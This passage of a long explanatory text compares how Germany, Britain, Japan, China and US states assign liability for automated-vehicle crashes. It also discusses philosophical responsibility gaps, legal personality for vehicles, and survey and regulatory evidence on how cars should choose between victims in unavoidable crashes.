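The burden of proof matters most to her. Suppose she did nothing wrong but can't prove carelessness or a defect. In Germany she receives 400,000 euros. In Japan she receives the same unless the company can prove its three points, and in Britain she does if the car caused the accident. In California or Tennessee she receives nothing. The outcome in China is harder to predict, because its traffic law provides for full payment when the pedestrian is blameless and for no more than a tenth when the vehicle's side is blameless, so a court would have to decide which rule applies.

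Her own carelessness can matter almost as much. Suppose she can prove that the car reacted too slowly, but the court finds her 60% to blame for stepping out. A proportional reduction would leave her 160,000 euros in Germany, Britain or California, but she would receive nothing in Tennessee.

In Britain, the injured person has to show that the car was driving itself, because the insurer's special liability depends on it. If the records were missing, she would have to prove negligence instead. In Germany, the keeper pays whether a person or a computer was driving, and the difference affects only the cap on compensation. This makes the German rule more reliable for crashes with level 3 cars, where control may pass between the car and the driver just before the impact.

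A person who can prove a serious defect may receive far more in the United States than in Europe. The jury in the Benavides case valued Dillon Angulo's compensation at $70 million, before dividing responsibility between Tesla and the driver. But Angulo waited more than six years for that verdict, and most injured people do not have such strong evidence. The German and British systems suit an injured person with an ordinary claim and little money for lawyers.

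The caps matter much less. Even Germany's would affect only a crash with many victims or exceptionally expensive injuries.

### Differences that matter mostly to companies

Once the pedestrian has been compensated, it matters little to her whether the taxi company, its insurer or the maker bears the loss. The rules on recovery and the contracts between the companies determine that. If one company both makes the driving system and runs the taxis, as Waymo does, there may be nobody to recover from except a supplier.

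Even a claim as large as the pedestrian's may not be worth pursuing against the maker after a single crash. Suppose the insurer has paid out 400,000 euros, has a 30% chance of proving a defect, and would spend 100,000 euros on lawyers and experts. On average it would recover 120,000 euros, only 20,000 more than the case would cost. If it had paid for ten similar crashes and could use the same evidence for all of them, the average recovery would be 1.2 million euros, perhaps for little more in costs. Insurers with many customers are therefore more likely to pursue the maker, while a small insurer may absorb the loss.

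The roles defined in the various laws also matter mainly to companies. Germany's technical supervisor, Britain's authorised self-driving entity and Japan's operator have different duties, so a company working in all three countries has to organise its staff differently in each. These differences don't change the amount the pedestrian receives, unless the responsible company has no insurance and can't pay.

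For the person in the driver's seat, however, the differences are large. A level 3 user who looked away when the system allowed it would have to disprove fault in Germany and would be safe from most prosecutions in Britain once the 2024 Act is in force. In Shenzhen the user could have to pay first, though the Chinese draft law would move responsibility to the carmaker.

### Where comparative studies find the law unclear

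Roussou and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States and China on three criteria: how clearly the law identifies who is liable, how well its parts fit together, and how well it adapts to new technology. They judged Europe's common rules on defective products and motor insurance to be coherent, but each member state decides separately what drivers and owners owe. They considered Germany's Road Traffic Act a strong model. They found American safety oversight coherent at the federal level and thought that state experiments made the system adaptable. However, they rated it less clear for users because each state has its own liability rules. They rated China poorly on clarity because rules differ between cities, including on whether the driver or the manufacturer is responsible.

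The researchers based these judgements on laws and earlier studies, and did not measure how long victims wait or how much they receive. How clear the rules are also depends on who is using them. A pedestrian in Shenzhen can easily find out that a driverless taxi's owner or manager should pay her, but a manufacturer selling cars across China has to work out many cities' rules.

The 2026 study of ten countries sorts their laws into four types, according to whether the main responsibility falls on the driver, on an authorised entity backed by an insurer, on the manufacturer or operator, or on a mixture. It finds a different weakness in each:

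- *Driver responsible (China's national law).* Drivers struggle to prove that a system malfunctioned. Most Chinese product liability claims over driver assistance have failed, and companies have often refused to hand over complete data even after a court order.
- *Authorised entity and insurer (Britain).* The insurer's duty depends on whether the system was on, but the study finds no consistent British rules on who owns, stores and discloses the data. There is also a great deal of it, since an automated vehicle produces an estimated 3,600 gigabytes an hour.
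- *Manufacturer or operator (Germany and Japan).* The line between a product defect and poor operation is hard to draw. An operator may have to pay for software it can't inspect or update.
- *Mixture (the United States and Australia).* Rules differ between states, and courts may divide responsibility differently in similar cases.

In Germany, the Road Traffic Act makes the vehicle's keeper liable first, whoever was driving, and at level 3 the user is still legally the driver. The manufacturer pays only if somebody proves a defect or carelessness, so the study is wrong to report that manufacturers are liable while the system is driving. Victims don't need to know whether the manufacturer or the operator was responsible, so the uncertainty in German law is less serious for them than the study implies.

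Its main proposal for countries of this type would extend the same benefit to other victims. The manufacturer and the operator would each be liable to the injured person for the whole loss, and would then divide the cost according to what each controlled. For example, the manufacturer would pay if a faulty update caused the crash, and the operator would pay if skipped maintenance did. The pedestrian could claim from whichever company was easier to reach. Deciding what each company controlled would still require the data and expert evidence that insurers now find hard to get.

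Roussou and colleagues find that the law is least clear at level 3 in every region they compared. Many countries don't specify how attentive the user has to be or when responsibility passes to them after a takeover request. The researchers recommend a fixed reaction period during which the user can't be at fault, as long as the system keeps the car safe. They also want investigators to have quick access to a standard set of records showing whether the system was on and within its operating conditions, and when it asked the user to take over.

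## Whether the vehicle itself can be responsible

In every jurisdiction compared above, the pedestrian's claim is ultimately against a person, a company or an insurer, even in Tennessee, where the automated system counts as the driver. Some philosophers think the law misses a deeper problem, which is that there may be no human who deserves the blame when a machine that learns causes harm. They call this a responsibility gap. One proposed remedy is to make the vehicle itself legally responsible.

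### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004) gives the best-known version in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that responsibility for a machine normally follows control over it. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible, because they knew what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Learning machines don't fit this pattern, because their behaviour also depends on what they have learned since leaving the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Another is a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child. His argument has three steps:

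1. People deserve blame for harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over a particular act of a learning machine.
3. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm that the act causes.

Matthias doesn't think society will give up such machines, so he expects the gap to widen.

### Testing the argument on the junction crash

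Most people would accept the first step, but the control can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still to blame for drinking before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use this example in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* to show how responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. In the junction crash, the maker had earlier chosen to let the car pass parked vans at 50 km/h and to release software that reacted slowly.

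No engineer could have known that this car would meet this pedestrian, so the second step is true of the particular act. But the maker could have foreseen crashes of this kind. With the figures used earlier, a car at 50 km/h hits a hidden pedestrian once in every 4 million vans it passes, so a fleet that passes 100 million vans will have about 25 such collisions. Matthias replies that statistics don't guarantee anything about a single case. But we blame a driver who speeds past a school whether or not the driver knew which child would step out.

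The second step is also more convincing for Matthias's lift than for a robotaxi. The lift learns by trial and error while carrying passengers, so it can't avoid making mistakes. Makers usually release one version of driving software to a whole fleet, and they can first test it on thousands of simulated vans. Tests can still miss a flaw, because engineers can't directly read what a neural network has learned, but someone decides how much testing is enough. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. A person who knowingly uses dangerous equipment controlled by a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does.

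The conclusion therefore holds only for some crashes. If the maker had chosen a careful speed and tested thoroughly, but the car braked late because of a rare reflection that no reasonable test would have included, probably nobody would deserve blame. The same is true when a careful human driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked car.

### Users who share the risk

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider whether the people who use the cars are responsible for crashes. They assume that automated cars will be safer than average drivers, and worry that heavy liability would stop manufacturers from developing them. They would still hold a manufacturer liable if it knowingly sold a car with a major safety defect.

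Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it is wrong to blame users for failing to intervene if people typically can't do so in time. In German statistics for 2005 to 2009, cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres. If an automated car had one every 2 million, a person travelling 15,000 kilometres a year would have to watch the road for about 133 years to catch one accident. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin regard it as a form of defamation for the state to blame someone for a death they had no real chance of preventing.

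But users choose to expose other people to a risk. Holding each user responsible for their own car's crashes would make blame depend on luck, because users whose cars crash have done nothing different from other users. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore want all users to share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on mileage. If Waymo's claims record is a guide, this would cost a few cents a mile.

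This would pay the pedestrian in the junction crash, but it would give nobody a reason to choose a safer car unless the premium varied with each maker's record. Nyholm raises another objection, based on the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap". People who have lost a relative often want someone to be punished, and an insurance payment may not satisfy them. The argument for protecting manufacturers has also weakened since 2014, as robotaxi companies have expanded in the United States without special protection from liability.

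### Humans and machines acting together

Nyholm thinks the responsibility gap mostly disappears once we see that the car doesn't act alone. He accepts that an automated car has a limited kind of agency, because it pursues goals and follows rules under supervision. He compares it to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child does most of the work.

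To find the responsible humans, Nyholm proposes questions such as those below.

| Question | Answer in the junction crash |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the car and can stop it? | The taxi company |
| Whose preferences set its driving style? | The maker's |
| Who is best placed to observe how it drives? | The taxi company and the maker, through fleet data |
| Who broadly understands how it works? | The maker |

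The passenger chose only the destination. Nyholm admits that such questions don't settle how to divide responsibility among the others. Having the most control also doesn't prove that a company did anything wrong. The company may owe the pedestrian an explanation and a software fix even if it doesn't deserve blame.

When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California in 2016, the company accepted "some responsibility" and promised to update its software. After a fatal Autopilot crash that May, Tesla insisted that the customer was always in control, but it promised better sensors. In both cases, only the company could change how its other cars drove, whoever was to blame.

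### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to remain in control of decisions to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions that designers can apply to other machines, including cars.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a car might slow down near parked vans only because most of the vans it had encountered were on streets with low speed limits. It would then drive too fast past a van on a 50 km/h road.

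*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose the maker's engineers know that the car reacts slowly near vans, but assume the taxi company will avoid streets with vans. The taxi company accepts responsibility for the routes, but believes the car can handle vans. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so a responsibility gap exists before anyone is hurt. The companies could close it by sharing the test results and naming a person to approve each route.

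The conditions for meaningful control do not require anyone to steer or watch the car. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a paper commissioned by the Dutch road authority, Santoni de Sio (2016) expected cars to need a human driver or supervisor for another 10 to 15 years. Driverless taxis arrived sooner, so control now depends more on engineers, managers and remote staff. Road design can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under meaningful control if it drove in a separate lane.

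The weakness of the approach is that people have to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the car must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these are moral judgements that people may disagree about. Their conditions can show that nobody considered the hidden pedestrian, but not whether 30 km/h was slow enough.

### Denying or welcoming the gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes three groups: people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who find them worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group and rejects both the calls to halt AI and the attempts to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has created one.

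Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that no one will be to blame for some harms, but don't think this is new. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technically feasible and fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that engineers agree on standards of care for bridges, while the standards for AI are still in dispute. They also don't want engineers alone to decide how much risk is acceptable. This shows that the standards need work, but not that a blameless crash is a moral problem once good standards exist.

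*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Its argument concerns choices in which every option sacrifices something morally important and a machine might spare a person the burden of choosing. This has little bearing on the junction crash, because slowing down would have delayed a passenger by about three seconds.

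### Giving the vehicle legal personality

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so legal personality does not depend on the ability to deserve blame. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

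*Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* describes two ways to make a car itself liable. In one, the car is a legal person and owes damages directly. In the other, the car is a kind of company and its owner is the shareholder. Either would give the pedestrian a single defendant, so she would not have to work out which company caused the crash.

There are three main objections:

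- *The car has no assets.* If a car-company owned only a car worth 100,000 euros, the pedestrian could not collect the other 300,000. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but it already works without making the car a legal person.
- *Penalties would not deter it.* Fining a company affects shareholders and managers, who can change what it does. A car has no savings to protect and no fear of punishment, and its maker controls the software.
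- *It could shield the people behind it.* Shareholders normally risk only what they invested. An operator could make each taxi a separate company and leave the rest of its money out of reach.

Mukherjee and Chang compare AI with slaves in Roman law, who had no legal personality but could manage a fund for their masters. A master was fully liable for business he had ordered, and otherwise liable up to the value of the fund. A similar rule for cars would keep a human or company responsible, but the cap could leave an injured pedestrian without full compensation. The comparison is also morally limited, because slaves were people and the law was wrong to deny them legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personality to AI.

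Lawmakers could make a car a legal person, as they have done with companies. But keeper's liability and rules that make the insurer pay first already give the pedestrian someone to claim from, without the disadvantages of making the car a legal person.

### Why self-monitoring is not enough for blame

A vehicle that is self-aware in the engineering sense, such as the German motorway truck, could monitor its own steering perfectly without understanding why a collision would matter to the person in the next lane.

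Nyholm reserves the term "responsible agency" for something that can understand criticism and defend or change its conduct in response. On that view, a car would need a stronger kind of self-awareness that included at least the ability to:

- recognise a past action as its own and know its actual reasons for it;
- understand that it hurt someone and why that counts against what it did;
- judge criticism by principles it accepts, and sometimes reject the criticism;
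- change its driving because the criticism was right, without waiting for engineers to retrain it.

Some philosophers would add the capacity to suffer to the conditions for responsibility. Nyholm describes Robert Sparrow's argument that it makes no sense to hold a machine responsible if it can't suffer from punishment. Philosophers disagree about whether meeting these conditions requires consciousness.

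A fluent apology would not make a car responsible for a crash. A maker could connect a language model to the car, and the model might explain convincingly why the car braked late. But the car would only be producing text about responsibility unless the explanation matched what controlled the brakes and criticism could change how the car drove.

Better self-monitoring may make it easier to blame humans. If the car had recorded thousands of earlier moments when its recognition models disagreed near parked vans, the maker would find it harder to argue that the crash was unforeseeable.

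### Gaps in blame and gaps in compensation

"Responsibility gap" can mean that nobody deserves blame or that nobody has to pay. The two can occur separately, as three versions of the junction crash show.

| Why the car braked late | Who deserves blame | Payment in Germany | Payment in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers knew of the delay and released the car anyway | The managers | 400,000 euros | 400,000 euros if she can prove it |
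| Ordinary testing would have revealed the delay | Whoever decided to skip the testing | 400,000 euros | 400,000 euros if she can prove it |
| No reasonable test would have revealed the delay | Probably nobody | 400,000 euros | Nothing, unless she can prove a defect |

The law can make someone compensate victims without proof of fault, as Germany does. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways for society to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

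The law can't make a blameless person deserve blame, but it can give named people the information, authority and duty to plan ahead and prevent some of the crashes for which nobody would be to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that compensating victims without asking who was at fault may weaken this active responsibility, especially in companies that can easily afford the damages. They also distinguish blame from accountability, the duty to explain one's decisions. The law can require the maker to tell the pedestrian why its car didn't stop, even if nobody deserves punishment.

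## Choosing between victims in an unavoidable crash

Engineers and managers decide how fast an automated car passes parked vans long before anyone steps out from behind one. They may also have to decide in advance whom the car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. This resembles the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track with five people on it and a track with one.

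*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) quotes a case that the German jurist Josef Kohler invented in 1915, in which a driver who can't stop will kill somebody whether he steers left, right or straight ahead. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver afterwards, whereas the maker of an automated car has to choose beforehand what the car will do.

### Why makers have to settle it in advance

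A crash poses this dilemma only if every available manoeuvre will kill or seriously injure somebody, the car still has enough control to choose between them, and different manoeuvres harm different people. The original junction crash doesn't qualify, because only one person was in danger and braking earlier would have been better for everyone.

The argument for settling the matter in advance combines points from Kirchmair and from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*:

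1. Millions of cars will eventually meet even very unlikely situations.
2. The software will do something in each of them, whether or not anybody wrote a rule for it.
3. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second, but the designers have months to think.
4. The designers are therefore responsible for what the car does, and should choose it deliberately.

This is convincing, but it doesn't show that a car needs software for ranking victims. A rule to always brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane covers every dilemma. The car's makers are responsible for that rule and for the deaths that swerving would have prevented.

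Kirchmair argues that the law should set how automated vehicles choose between victims, because companies and private individuals have no right to make life-or-death decisions outside emergencies. He objects to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would prioritize their occupants over pedestrians. Mercedes's parent company soon denied that this was its policy.

### Six candidate rules and one hard case

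Suppose three pedestrians step out from behind a van, too close for the car to stop. If the car stays in its lane, it kills all three. If it swerves left, it kills a man waiting on the pavement. If it swerves right, it falls off an embankment and kills its only passenger. The example treats these deaths as certain, which they never are on a real road.

| Rule | What the car does | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
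| Fewest deaths | Swerves left or right | The man on the pavement or the passenger |
| Protect the occupants | Stays in its lane or swerves left | The three pedestrians or the man on the pavement |
| Protect people outside | Swerves right | The passenger |
| Never swerve into a bystander | Stays in its lane or swerves right | The three pedestrians or the passenger |
| Choose at random | Each option a third of the time | 1.67 people on average |
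| Let the owner set it | Whatever the owner chose | Probably not the passenger |

Several of these rules need a tie-breaker before an engineer could program them. Even "fewest deaths" doesn't determine whether the car should kill the man on the pavement or the passenger, since one person dies either way.

The best argument for *fewest deaths* is that nobody knows beforehand which role they will have in a crash. Someone equally likely to be any of the five people would have a 60% chance of dying if the car stayed in its lane and a 20% chance if it swerved. But people are not equally likely to have each role, and the rule would put someone who usually walks alone at greater risk than someone who usually walks in a group. The man on the pavement could also object that he was in no danger until the car steered at him.

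*Protecting the occupants* appeals to buyers, and an engineer can predict what will happen to a belted passenger better than what will happen to someone outside the car. However, it puts the danger on pedestrians, who don't benefit from the trip. *Protecting people outside* puts the danger on the passenger, who does benefit, but few people would want to ride in such a car, and pranksters could force it off the road by stepping in front of it.

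*Never swerving into a bystander* depends on a distinction between people who are already in danger and people whom the car would put in danger. Many people find that distinction important, though in this case following the rule might lead to two more deaths. *Choosing at random* gives all five people the same two-thirds chance of survival, but leads to more deaths on average than the best option.

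*Letting the owner set the rule* respects the owner's wishes but not those of anyone else at risk. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that it could also make the owner easier to blame. A robotaxi's owner is a company, so a business would still make the decision.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in total.

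| Survey | Participants | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Does the answer depend on how many pedestrians the car would save? | 23% approval for saving one, and more for larger numbers |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative? | Median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
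| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between different algorithms? | The self-sacrificing car got a median of 50 for morality and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | Median of 21, against 59 without the law |

Participants thus wanted other people to own self-sacrificing cars but preferred protective ones for themselves. A law requiring self-sacrifice could solve that problem, but the researchers worry that it would delay a safer technology. If automated cars would halve road deaths and the law led people to buy 10% fewer of them, a country with 3,000 road deaths a year would have about 150 more deaths a year than without the law. That is probably far more than the number of lives the sacrifice rule could save.

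The participants were internet users paid 25 cents each, and none of them could actually buy such a car. The surveys also drew attention to the sacrifice. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between cars that differed in five ways, including price, yearly accident probability and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices. They cared much more about having a low accident probability and having the manufacturer or software developer, not the driver, be responsible for accidents.

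This weakens the prediction that a sacrifice rule would deter buyers, at least when they see the rule alongside ordinary features. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, so they may think about the rule even less.

### The Moral Machine and its regional clusters

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a game-like website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car was about to kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chose which group died. The software varied nine features, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

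The researchers then calculated how much each feature changed a character's probability of survival. The probability was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on its course.

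Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers found three clusters.

| Cluster | Where | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Stronger preference for saving the larger number |
| Eastern | Includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status |
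| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership | Stronger preference for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

The clusters differ mainly in how strong the preferences are. Respondents from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were also less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. This difference would matter to a manufacturer that sold the same software everywhere.

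These results come from visitors to the website, who were not a representative sample of their countries. Each scenario also stated exactly who the characters were and who would die, whereas a car has to estimate both.

### What people choose when equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine gave participants no way to say that a person's sex or age should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this omission mattered, using 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose which group the car should save, as in the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

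When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. For age, 77.3% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people. In a third study with 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered personal features.

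Bigman and Gray compare the Moral Machine to a survey that forces people to choose between killing a black person and a white person. The answers might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want cars to choose victims by race.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equal treatment, because that was the only one of the three options that did not mention killing. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording in their second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Support for treating people equally regardless of age fell to 61.1%, still a majority.

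Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who could set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured the young, the larger group and people crossing legally. They preferred equality for social status, although their earlier choices had favoured high-status characters. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle.

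### The newest studies

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" doesn't tell an engineer what to program. A car that ignores a person's sex still needs some other basis for deciding where to go. The researchers therefore offered 102 people a specific impartial rule in each dilemma, which was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

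| | Chose the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| Stay on course | 76% |
| Choose at random | 67% |
| Alternate | 61% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

The first three rows compare the rules and the last three compare the dilemmas. Most participants rejected impartiality when a child's life was at stake, which agrees more with the Moral Machine than with Bigman and Gray. The sample was small, but the differences were large.

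In three experiments, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026, *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*) found support for a different rule, which gives passengers and pedestrians an equal chance of survival even if one side has more people. In the hard case, a fair coin toss between the passenger and the three pedestrians would kill two people on average, while going off the embankment would kill one.

People's answers also depend on whose perspective they take. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine, with participants in the United States and Denmark. People who imagined being the passenger became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, and those who imagined being the pedestrian became more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

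There is strong evidence that people don't want cars to consider sex or social status. Their answers about age and the number of people at risk depend on the options and wording in the survey, so lawmakers can't take a rule directly from the results.

### Objections to the whole exercise

One objection to debating these choices is that they are too rare to matter. If one fatal crash in a hundred involved a real choice between victims, which is a guess, human drivers in the United States would face such a choice about every 8 billion miles, nearly thirty times the distance Waymo has driven. Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule however rare the cases are, and that nobody knows the true rate, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. The reply justifies having a rule, but a company with limited engineering time would save more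 lives by working on ordinary braking.

*A car in trouble has too little control or information to choose.* The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that these scenarios are odd because they require a car that can't avoid a crash but has enough control to pick its victim. He thought everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, deserved more attention. Physics partly supports his argument, because steering uses tyre grip that would otherwise be available for braking. If a car that could brake at 8 metres per second squared uses 5 of that to swerve, about 6.2 is left for braking, and its stopping distance from 50 km/h grows from 12 metres to 15.5. A car that swerves and still crashes will therefore usually hit harder than if it had only braked.

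An automated vehicle's sensors may also fail to identify the people it would have to choose between. Uber's system in Tempe never classified Elaine Herzberg correctly, so it could hardly have compared her with another victim. Designers can reasonably use probabilities instead of certainties, but the dilemma then becomes a question about sharing risk, which arises on every trip.

*Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2018) calls the trolley framing "grossly misleading". A trolley dilemma has no good solution by design, whereas engineers can nearly always find a better one, for example by fitting a more expensive sensor that works in rain. The paper treats choosing a cheap sensor as an ethical decision too, and a far more common one than choosing between victims.

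In 2016, Nyholm and another philosopher, Jilles Smids, listed further differences between trolley problems and real crashes. Many people design a car over several years, while the person in a trolley problem decides alone and at once. Trolley problems also set aside legal responsibility and assume that the outcomes are certain. These are good reasons not to program cars to follow a philosopher's verdict on trolley problems. But better sensors make dilemmas rarer without eliminating them, and designers still determine what the car does in those that remain.

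Unlike Holstein and colleagues, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) treats every imminent collision at a junction as a form of trolley problem. It proposes to train cars by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's choices and the system learns to produce the ones they prefer. This would avoid writing a rule by hand, but the car would learn any preference those people have. If they had to choose between a child and an old man, the car would probably learn to favour the child, which German law forbids.

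*A majority preference doesn't make a rule right.* Most people once accepted moral views that are now plainly wrong. Following majority preferences could also lead to odd results. In two Chinese experiments with 254 and 269 people, Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, found that participants would rather leave choices between victims to human drivers than to AI. Following that preference would rule out driverless cars.

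The regional clusters make the problem harder. *The Relativistic Car* discusses whether a culture's dominant beliefs can justify a crash rule within that culture. If they can, a car should perhaps change its rule when it crosses a border. Otherwise, some regions' beliefs are wrong, and surveys don't show which.

Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but think they must know it to explain an unpopular rule. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes a middle way, in which policymakers look for policies that fit both public attitudes and established ethical principles. This approach could give weight to a preference for saving more lives, which several ethical theories support, but not to a preference for high-status victims.

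### The German Ethics Commission's 20 rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, carmakers' representatives and others, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, four of which matter most here.

- *Rule 5* tells makers to prevent dilemmas from arising, through better sensors and brakes, cautious driving and limits on where cars operate.
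- *Rule 7* puts human life above animals and property.
- *Rule 8* holds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- *Rule 9* bans any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another, and forbids people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who don't. However, it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

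Rule 9 seems to contradict itself, because minimising the number of victims looks like offsetting them against one another. The commission argues that a general program can be in everybody's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk to all. The program must reduce the risk to every road user equally. This condition is hard to meet if people who walk alone are chosen as victims more often than people in groups.

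In the hard case, rule 9 forbids swerving into the man on the pavement, who has no part in the danger. The choice between the three pedestrians and the passenger is less clear. The commission rejects any duty to sacrifice oneself for others, but thinks it might be right to save as many people as possible when several are already in danger. Its members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

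Rule 9's ban on weighing personal features such as age conflicts with the public's wish to save children. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma. But if cars could weigh age, it would be hard to justify excluding other personal features, and a clear ban is also easier to check. Bigman and Gray note that a car can obey the ban by not detecting such features. On an ordinary street, however, a car should recognise children so that it can slow down near them, and the ban allows this because it applies only to unavoidable crashes.

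### What became law, and the European report

Germany's Road Traffic Act adopted part of this in 2021. According to the Library of Congress, a level 4 car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

The Act has no rule on saving the larger number and doesn't forbid sacrificing bystanders. In the hard case, a maker could choose any of the three manoeuvres without breaking the Act's ban, provided the choice didn't depend on who the people were. Kirchmair concludes that the Act is not yet a model for other countries. He thinks the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights supports minimising harm, possibly even when this means offsetting some lives against others.

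In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Bonnefon chaired the group, but it did not recommend turning survey answers into rules. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It suggested that the car's behaviour could be acceptable if it followed from the same risk-sharing principles as the rest of its driving, and if those principles made roads safer and protected different groups of road users more equally. This approach largely avoids the question of whom to hit, but it fits the uncertainty in real crashes better than a ranking of victims does.

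### Whether following the rule protects a maker in court

In Germany, the rule for choosing between victims hardly affects the victim's first claim. If the car kills a pedestrian on the pavement, the keeper's insurer has to pay the pedestrian's family, however carefully the maker programmed the choice.

The German ban on choosing victims by age matters more in a product liability claim against the maker. Under the new EU directive, a maker is not liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, so a family could not win by arguing that the car should have spared their child because of her age. But German law doesn't tell the car whether to swerve, so this defence would not cover the choice between staying in the lane and hitting the man on the pavement. If the car broke the ban, a court could presume that it was defective.

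The Ethics Commission calls every killing by an automated car a wrong. But it compares crash software to an airbag that kills someone by inflating improperly, and says a maker that did everything reasonable to minimise such risks is not liable.

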